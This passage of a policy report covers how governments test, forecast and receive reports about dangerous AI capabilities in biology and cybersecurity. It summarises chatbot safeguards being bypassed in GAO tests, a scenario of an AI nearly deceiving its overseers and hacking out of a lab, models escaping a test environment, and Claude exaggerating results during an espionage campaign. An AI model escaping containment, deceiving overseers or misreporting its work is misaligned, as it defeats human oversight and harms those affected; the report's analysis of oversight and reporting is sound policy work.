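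The study is also out of date. Participants started with models that were current in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available partway through. GPT-5.5 has since scored about eight points higher than o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Nobody knows whether that improvement would help a novice in the laboratory, since o3's high score had not translated into much success there. But a newer model that made fewer mistakes with sequences would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. Hong and colleagues also point to newer systems built for biology, and caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

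The trial's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would have a harder job. But an attacker could also practise for longer than eight weeks and study between sessions, which the trial's rules prohibited.

The biggest omission is trained people. A biologist can spot a wrong sequence and fix it, so advice that misled the novices could still save an expert time. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evaluators should therefore worry more about experts, and that AI will help experts first. This is plausible, but novices matter too because there are many more of them. If AI gave even a small fraction of them the skills of a trained virologist, the number of people capable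 of an attack could rise considerably.

Testing how much models help experts is harder. METR notes that researchers would have to recruit teams of specialists, and that success is difficult to define when the goal is something new. The work would also need stricter oversight, since a successful experiment could create dangerous knowledge.

Time is another difficulty, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the faster exams are still meaningful. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and two a year at that price would have used about a fifth to two-fifths of CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2025. However, METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money and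 suggests that AI companies could share the cost.

Companies have to decide on safeguards before they have such evidence. They typically set capability thresholds and add protections when a model reaches one. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its protections after concluding that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. A biological threshold is harder to apply, because exam scores come quickly but are weak evidence of real uplift, while a trial may finish after the model is in use. METR recommends that companies build and refine safeguards early, and decide in advance which results would require those safeguards to work reliably.

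### Why design tools need different tests

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge, while biological design tools could help them make something that doesn't exist in nature. In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra, who built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models at NIST before joining RAND, distinguished between lowering the barriers to acquiring a weapon, getting around controls on materials, and designing something novel. The host noted that scientists had shown earlier that year that AI could design entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

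A model's ability to produce new biological designs is hard to test. Evaluators can grade its answers about a known virus because someone already knows the correct answers, but nobody can be sure that a new design works until a laboratory makes it. If the design is for something harmful, making it could create the danger the test was meant to prevent. Evaluators can instead test harmless designs or use other software to predict how a design would behave, but then they have to judge how well the results apply to dangerous designs.

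The exams and conversations that evaluators use for chatbots don't work for these tools, because a program that produces genetic sequences can't answer a question about a failed experiment. It may also be unable to refuse a request, and its developer may be a university laboratory that has no agreement with CAISI.

The boundary between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear, because a general-purpose agent can now choose a design tool, run it and interpret the output. This might let people without specialist training use these tools. SecureBio tests how well agents use them with nine tasks based on a protein design project. GPT-5.5 showed a good understanding of the available tools but refused most of the tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) made an initial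 assessment of the same ability and called for targeted testing of what agents can design.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose federal rules for advanced AI models and autonomous laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability, either separately or in combination. Testing systems together could identify a chatbot and a design tool that each look acceptable alone but are much more capable when combined. However, there are many combinations to test, and each newly released tool adds more.

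### The GAO's test of chatbot safeguards

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, but a government also needs to know how much of that ability the public can reach. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this in spring 2026 by covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a mass-casualty attack using explosives, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO did not test a biological scenario.

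All four chatbots applied safeguards, such as refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it feasible. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

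GAO did not measure that saving, however. When Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over an internet search, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and that GAO agreed there were too few trials for statistical significance. Some of the chatbots' answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps.

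The test is therefore weak evidence of uplift but good evidence that the safeguards were unreliable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) noted that the developers did not know about the test, so they couldn't prepare for it. The investigators also used the same products as everyone else. The safeguards may have improved since then. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but GAO did not independently verify this.

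The results may not apply to biology, because developers have built classifiers specifically for biological, chemical and nuclear requests. GAO or CAISI could use the same covert method to test those classifiers. They would need to include a comparison group that had only a search engine, and to have experts who could stop the test before it produced anything dangerous.

### The missing biological benchmark

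Governments could contribute most by running tests that private groups can't safely publish. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so even a perfect score would not directly show that a model could help with a weapon. CAISI and the Energy Department's national laboratories could ask models more sensitive questions in classified facilities and compare the answers with what the government knows about past weapons programmes. Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration is a precedent from the nuclear field.

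But Executive Order 14409 requires a classified benchmark only for cyber capabilities. If a model were mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping people make pathogens, the NSA's director would have no basis under the order to designate it as a covered frontier model, and the government would get no early access to it under the order's framework. Vaccine developers and public-health laboratories would also not get the head start that critical infrastructure operators can get with a powerful hacking model.

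CAISI can still test such a model under its voluntary agreements. But there is no set threshold, and no official is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed one, so a worrying result would not automatically lead to any action.

The government would have to adapt the cyber process for biology because laboratory trials take longer. A cyber range gives a clear result in days, but participants in the novice trial needed eight weeks in the laboratory, nearly twice the 30 days of access that the order allows. A biological process would probably have to rely on exams and red-teaming before a model's release, with regular laboratory trials to check whether the quick tests still predict their results. Officials would also have to set the threshold carefully, since many of the same abilities help people develop vaccines and drugs.

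Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further and would make biosecurity evaluations compulsory before release, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards. This would cover developers that decline voluntary testing. The government would also have to say how much evidence is enough to hold back a model, which is difficult when the best trial so far can't distinguish between no uplift and a doubling.

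Officials could accept some uncertainty when a company releases a model that stays on its servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR warns that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed. A developer planning to publish a model's weights would therefore need stronger evidence beforehand, and might have to wait for a laboratory trial.

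## Forecasting capabilities and planning for what cannot be forecast

A test measures what a model can do on the day of the test, but governments often need years to prepare. Developers launched four new frontier models during the novice laboratory trial, whereas a federal rule typically takes two to three years to complete. Officials therefore have to start some of the work before any model has the ability that worries them.

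Governments have four main methods for looking ahead. Trend extrapolation uses past measurements to calculate a growth rate, from which planners can estimate when a capability might reach a given level. Expert and crowd forecasts give probabilities. Horizon scanning produces a list of early signs of possible change. Scenarios describe how a crisis might unfold, which helps planners list what the government would need to do but can't do yet.

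### The trend in hacking ability

The best public trend comes from the short hacking tasks that UK AISI gives to each new model. UK AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to finish it. Its staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

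UK AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate implied, and UK AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

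Other researchers have found similar rates. UK AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks, a broader field than hacking, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested hacking ability with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Because these estimates agree, the rapid growth is probably not an accident of UK AISI's tasks. But Lyptus used METR's method, and UK AISI's is similar, so all three estimates could share the same faults.

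The doubling time UK AISI estimated before Mythos Preview doesn't depend much on any one model. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the token cap, models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon. UK AISI also found in summer 2026 that raising the limits on computing power changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the doubling time partly reflects how much computing power the evaluator chose to allow.

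### How much warning a trend gives

A doubling time is useful to planners because they can convert it into a warning time. Suppose officials choose a level of ability that they consider dangerous and a lower level at which an alarm sounds. Then:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ alarm level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. If officials worry about models that can reliably complete 80-hour hacking tasks, and they set the alarm at 10 hours, the dangerous level is eight times the alarm level, or three doublings away. Three doublings take 24 months at UK AISI's first rate and about 14 months at its second.

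| Gap between alarm and danger | Warning if ability doubles every 8 months | Warning if ability doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 months | about 5 months |
| Fourfold | 16 months | about 9 months |
| Eightfold | 24 months | about 14 months |
| Sixteenfold | 32 months | about 19 months |

Planners can also use the formula in reverse to set the alarm. If a response takes two years, the alarm has to go off at one-eighth of the dangerous level when ability doubles every 8 months, but at about one thirty-fourth when it doubles every 4.7 months. A model at one thirty-fourth of the dangerous level may look harmless, so officials would struggle to justify an expensive programme.

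This assumes steady growth, and UK AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. If the first model after the alarm were four times as capable as the previous one, two of the three doublings would happen at once, leaving one doubling, or less than five months at the faster rate. Officials also need some of the warning time to test the model, report the result and agree on what to do.

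Defenders may get some extra time because openly released models trail the best private ones. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the gap in hacking ability was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that this gap lets defenders with access to the strongest private models act before anyone can download something comparable. The gap does not help against an attacker who steals a private model or gets past its safeguards.

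The dangerous level is the hardest number to estimate. UK AISI's tests don't show how well a model would do against a defended network, so nobody can say which task length corresponds to serious harm. In the example above, the alarm would probably have gone off already, because Mythos Preview never failed the longest tasks, but those tasks are too short to show how far the model still is from the dangerous level.

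Biology doesn't have a comparable trend. Scores on written exams can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. The best result SecureBio has reported on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by about eight points in a year, but it's unclear how much closer that brings anyone to a working weapon. Governments therefore have to rely more on judgement for biological risk.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

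The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is the largest survey of expert judgement on this question. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had predicted geopolitical events unusually well in past tournaments. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change in 13 situations where AI had gained some new ability.

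The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025. The institute thinks models have probably also gained a second of the 13 abilities, which is giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

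A government that had used those dates to plan would have been at least five years late. In a later survey, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the novice laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 16%, although the groups were small enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

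Forecasters therefore expected too little progress on exams and too much help in the laboratory, so an official can't correct their forecasts by moving them all earlier or all later. The two errors are consistent with each other, since someone who assumes that exam scores translate into laboratory skill will be surprised by the trial.

People may also react less to a worrying result when it arrives than they predicted they would. In the first survey, experts said that the risk would be five times as high once AI matched the top virologists. By the time of the second, o3 had done so, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. However, the second survey had different participants and a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and some participants may not have known about o3's result.

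Medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree. In the second survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times as high, at 1% or more. Parry and colleagues then told participants the trial's results, and 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates varied considerably less.

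Nobody will be able to check these probabilities in 2028. Forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% both mean that such an epidemic is very unlikely that year, so if none occurs, that will be little evidence for one forecast over the other. Forecasters can be scored on events that happen sooner, such as the results of exams and trials, and their record so far is mixed.

The forecasts may be more useful for comparing policies. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required frontier models to be private and protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and made synthesis screening compulsory. The experts therefore believed that these protections would remove most of the added risk. But the requirement that models be private is already in doubt, because developers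 such as Moonshot AI publish the weights of some of their strongest models.

Researchers can also calculate a probability by estimating the factors that contribute to it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It considers a scenario in which AI helps people plan attacks and raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the expected severity of a typical attack. This approach lets critics dispute a single assumption and recalculate the result.

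### Scanning for early signs

Trends and probabilities only help once someone knows what to ask about. Horizon scanning is meant to find questions nobody has thought to ask yet. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) divides it into five stages: deciding what to look for, identifying possible signs and where they might appear, monitoring those sources, judging which signs matter, and reporting to decision-makers.

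Teams mostly collect weak signals, which are observations that could mean several things. A rise in a field's research spending or patents may or may not point to a coming breakthrough. For biological threats, a team might watch for new design tools that run on cheap computers, or for AI agents that make existing tools easier to use. A quick experiment can sometimes show what a signal means. In October 2026, for example, UK AISI described testing whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

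AI can help with the reading that scanning requires, but Miles and colleagues warn that people have to check its work. When they asked Microsoft's Copilot for signals that a disease might spread beyond its first outbreak, it gave practically the same list as it had for outbreaks in general. The main difficulty with scanning is deciding when to act. A team that waits for several signals to agree will raise fewer false alarms but give less notice.

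### Scenarios and the gaps they expose

Scenario planners ask what the government would do if a particular crisis happened, without needing to know how likely it is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the US government. For each of three threats, it tells a plausible story, lists the ways officials could detect, prevent or respond to the threat, and then looks for gaps. The threats are an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

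In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research, first by two or three times and then by ten. Tests suggest the system can nearly deceive the scientists overseeing it, and the safety staff fear it will soon be able to hack out of the company's secure research space. Some employees want to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

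That last detail is a gap officials could close however likely the scenario is. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, along with regular interviews with company employees, auditors inside the companies, written response plans and drills. The scenario has also proved fairly realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, though the consequences were far milder than in the scenario.

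The method's weakness is that the scenario writers choose which futures to consider. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios rest on assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. If all of those assumptions are false, some of the threats become much less likely. A government that prepares well for the three scenarios may also remain unprepared for a crisis that none of them describes.

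### Planning without ranking the threats

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, see a deeper problem in how governments use predictions. Officials usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for symptomless spread, which occurred with COVID-19. AI threats may be even harder to rank because experts' timelines differ enormously and abilities can appear abruptly. The British security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which could exclude an AI threat until little time is left to prepare.

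Mengesha and colleagues propose a four-step method for governments to prepare abilities that would be useful in many different crises. They call these abilities "capabilities", meaning what a government can do rather than what a model can do.

The first step is to build a varied library of scenarios. The pilot covered biological threats, cyber threats, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each, the researchers picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. In biology, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether that person was authorised to use the AI, and whether access to it was concentrated or widespread. This forces planners to consider accidents as well as attacks. Otherwise, they may focus too heavily on attacks, as in an American set of national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, where 12 of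 the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

Next, planners list what a government might have to do by pairing actions with targets. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" describes the ability to cut off a model people are already using. The researchers listed 65 such pairs.

In the third step, they rate each pair against each scenario. They ask whether the crisis would call for the pair, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how much it would help and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale.

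Finally, the government chooses a rule for setting priorities. A cautious government might want abilities that help in as many scenarios as possible and rarely backfire, while another might want abilities that protect against the worst cases. Officials can apply any of these rules to the same ratings, so they don't have to redo them when their priorities change.

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 pairs, and no more than two people rated each one. Under most rules, two kinds of coordination ranked highest: mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model did so in 32%. The team judged that governments could improvise more in biological and cyber crises than in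 a loss of control, because they already have institutions that deal with disease and hacking.

#### What the method saves and what still needs a forecast

The method's main benefit is that officials can take some useful precautions without agreeing on how likely each threat is. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Both steps take few resources, and a government that skips them has to build its contacts during the emergency. Countries can also share a library of scenarios more easily than intelligence, since the scenarios don't contain secrets.

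But the method still depends on several predictions. To judge whether a government could improvise a response in time, planners have to assume how fast the crisis would develop. And if no government has ever tried an action, its effectiveness score is an educated guess.

The choice of scenarios also acts as a hidden forecast. Suppose a library has eight cyber and eight biological scenarios, and some ability helps in every cyber scenario but no biological one, so it is useful in half of the library. If the planners added eight more cyber scenarios, its score would rise to two-thirds, although nobody had learned anything new about the danger. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Planners could correct for it by weighting the scenarios, but choosing the weights would mean estimating likelihoods again.

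The method helps least with expensive preparations. It can show that a government would need an ability, but not how much to spend on it compared with other things, or when to start. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers. A government could therefore use their method to decide what belongs on the list, then use trends and forecasts to decide when to begin the items that are too expensive to keep ready all the time, such as a factory that may stand idle for a decade. Cheaper steps, such as naming a lead agency, don't need a forecast.

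### China's emergency system

China has included AI in its general disaster management system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards to monitor and prevent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

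In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 applied those phases to generative AI. Its guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the country's latest economic plan also calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

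This approach gives officials a procedure before they know what kind of AI emergency they will face. In a modest example from early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, and central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. The national computer emergency team also warned that the agent might delete important data if it misunderstood an instruction.

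The early-warning phase is weaker for AI-enabled biological and cyber threats because it depends on measuring the risk. China requires many public-facing models to pass a security assessment before release, but the assessments focus on matters such as political content, discrimination and reliability. Developers don't have to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and set out in advance what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

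China may be starting to fill the gap in cybersecurity. Its national computer emergency response team announced an AI testing initiative on 18 May 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) listed as still under deliberation. The United States has roughly the opposite problem. It has more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, but its National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks when Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024.

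### Proposals to make foresight a duty

Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in a crisis. This would make one office responsible for forecasting, although it would face the same difficulties as other forecasters.

Congress has considered a narrower duty. H.R. 1736, described in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess how terrorists are using generative AI. The first assessment would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, followed by one each year for five more years. Each would cover terrorists' attempts during the previous calendar year to use AI to spread propaganda, recruit members, or develop or use chemical, biological, radiological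 or nuclear weapons, and would recommend countermeasures. The department would publish the unclassified part and brief Congress within 30 days. It would also exchange information with fusion centres, the state-run offices where federal and local agencies pool intelligence.

The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 0 on 3 September 2025 and sent it to the full House on 12 November. At that point it was awaiting a vote and imposed no duties. The committee's report does not cover later action.

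Public assessments could help local police and hospitals, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the work to cost less than $500,000 over five years. But the bill mostly requires a review of past events. Depending on the deadline, Congress might not read about a January incident until nearly two years later. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold in the year between assessments. The bill also requires the assessments to cover terrorists, but not cyberattacks, hostile states, or AI agents that act without instructions.

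The European Union asks companies for something closer to a forecast. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding law. Under the code, developers have to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached. They then estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier, so that authorities can prepare. Developers' estimates could be better than an outsider's because they know their own training plans, but regulators would have little way to check them.

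## How AI companies tell governments about capabilities, misuse and incidents

Governments depend on AI developers for current facts as well as forecasts. A company's staff are usually the first to see that a new model can do something dangerous, or that a customer is using one to break into networks. They also hold the logs that show what an agent did after it left its test environment. Outside testers catch some of this, but officials often don't learn of it early unless the company tells them.

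An AI company may warn a government that a model could do something dangerous, or report that a customer has already tried to misuse one. The company's testers usually find a dangerous capability before release, and the company can send the government their results and the safeguards it plans to use. The government may need weeks or months to prepare. The company's security staff spot misuse in account activity, and police, intelligence agencies and victims may need the details within hours because an intruder may still be inside a network.

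Sometimes the model itself causes an incident, as when an agent enters a computer it had no permission to use. The victim may notice the intrusion before the developer does, without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent. The victim needs to know immediately what the agent accessed or changed. Governments and other developers also need to know why the agent did it, which may take weeks to work out.

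### A plan for reporting dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for reporting AI capabilities that could do serious harm but may also help defenders. It is based loosely on the way security researchers report software flaws in private. Whoever discovers such a capability, whether company staff, government evaluators or independent researchers, would report it to a coordinator in government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, who would check the danger and act on it.

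A shorter version, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, follows one report through the system. A company finds that an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems on its own. It worries that attackers could use this ability against critical infrastructure, so it sends its evidence to the coordinator. The coordinator forwards the report to CISA, the lead agency for that kind of threat. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems and arranges a priority contract under which the developer and infrastructure operators regularly use the model to search those systems and patch the flaws it finds.

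The government's work in response to a report about biology would be slower. In O'Brien and colleagues' other example, the latest improvements to an open-source design tool meaningfully help people design pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so the reports mainly help the government track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

The proposal favoured the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, as coordinator. The bureau was already receiving test results from developers under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. Separate agencies would lead on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and other dangers. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president.

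Only some of these parts exist. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended companies' duty to report test results. Many groups still test models' capabilities, including CAISI and the companies' own testers. But no office is responsible for receiving capability reports on every subject and sending each to an agency that must respond. CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury each handle part of the work, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify who would act on a report about biology.

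California has revived part of the reporting duty through its frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries could reveal a dangerous capability before a model's release, but they go to a state emergency office rather than the federal agencies with the relevant expertise.

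The cryptography discoveries of late 2026 show that AI companies can effectively notify a government about a new capability without a formal system. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies then consulted officials about what to disclose and when. This gave the agencies time to prepare their public statement of 2 December.

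Outsiders can't check how quickly the companies reported their discoveries. The companies dated them only to "recent months", did not name the agency they told, and are withholding the exact timelines and their methods. The notice also gave the companies and the government a head start over everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities had set a goal of upgrading by the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. A bank that upgraded at that deadline would finish more than three years after the companies, although the government is now urging everyone to move faster.

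### Misuse and the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known misuse notice is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. It describes a group of hackers that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

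Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The authorities seem to have learned of the activity within about ten days of detection, but Anthropic did not name the agencies or say when it first contacted them. The public learned of the activity about two months after detection.

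Outsiders could verify little of the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no evidence tying the group to China. Some security researchers criticised it for not releasing technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. The estimate of how much work the AI did rests on logs that only Anthropic holds. The company did disclose that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have login details that didn't work.

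Some of this secrecy was reasonable, because victims may not want publicity and detailed logs could teach other attackers. But a government would need those logs, not just the public version, to tell how much the AI had added to what skilled hackers already do.

Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used a model on its servers. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, its developer could not have seen the attack or warned anyone.

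Misuse notices could give more warning in biology, since an attacker who gets advice from a chatbot still has to do the laboratory work. A developer might alert the police weeks or months before anyone was in danger. But it would have to judge a customer's intentions from conversations alone, and many people who ask about pathogens are students or researchers. Reporting everyone who asked would make the few dangerous cases harder to find and invade many people's privacy.

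### What the reporting laws require

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report what their models do, so the main legal duties come from US states and the European Union.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, an appropriate public authority | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
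| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | An AI office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

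Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that Illinois had passed SB 315, which provides for outside auditors to check whether a company is following its own safety framework. An auditor with access to the logs might find an incident that the company had missed or kept quiet about. A draft federal bill would go further and have auditors judge whether the framework is good enough. It would also set transparency rules like those of California and New York, but block state laws on AI development for three years.

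Even a short reporting deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of an incident. Most of California's categories require that someone be hurt or that a catastrophic risk materialize. An AI agent can break into several companies and steal data without meeting that standard. The European definition covers more kinds of harm, but it also mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a developer could see a serious warning sign and have no duty to report it.

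Federal rules on ordinary cyber incidents will fill part of the gap by requiring victims to report them. Under a rule that could take effect in early 2027, most larger companies in critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A power company would have to report an intrusion whether a person or an AI agent was behind it. But the company may not know which it was, and an AI developer that does know may have no similar duty to report.

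The government can also require companies to report through its purchasing contracts. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes contract terms that include cybersecurity reporting duties for companies supplying language models. The terms have applied to new federal solicitations since 19 October. They protect the government's own data and wouldn't cover an experimental model that no agency has bought.

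### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent oversteps its limits without being told to. This definition is much broader than California's. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies' definition applies even if the event affects nobody outside the developer.

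The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment would probably count if only the last layer of security stopped it. Hoefer argues that near misses are valuable because they show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, which a single accident cannot show.

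Three of the practices concern reporting. A developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target. It should also meet its legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA. After that, it can voluntarily send details to CAISI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to the National Law Review, these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on the systems it compromised.

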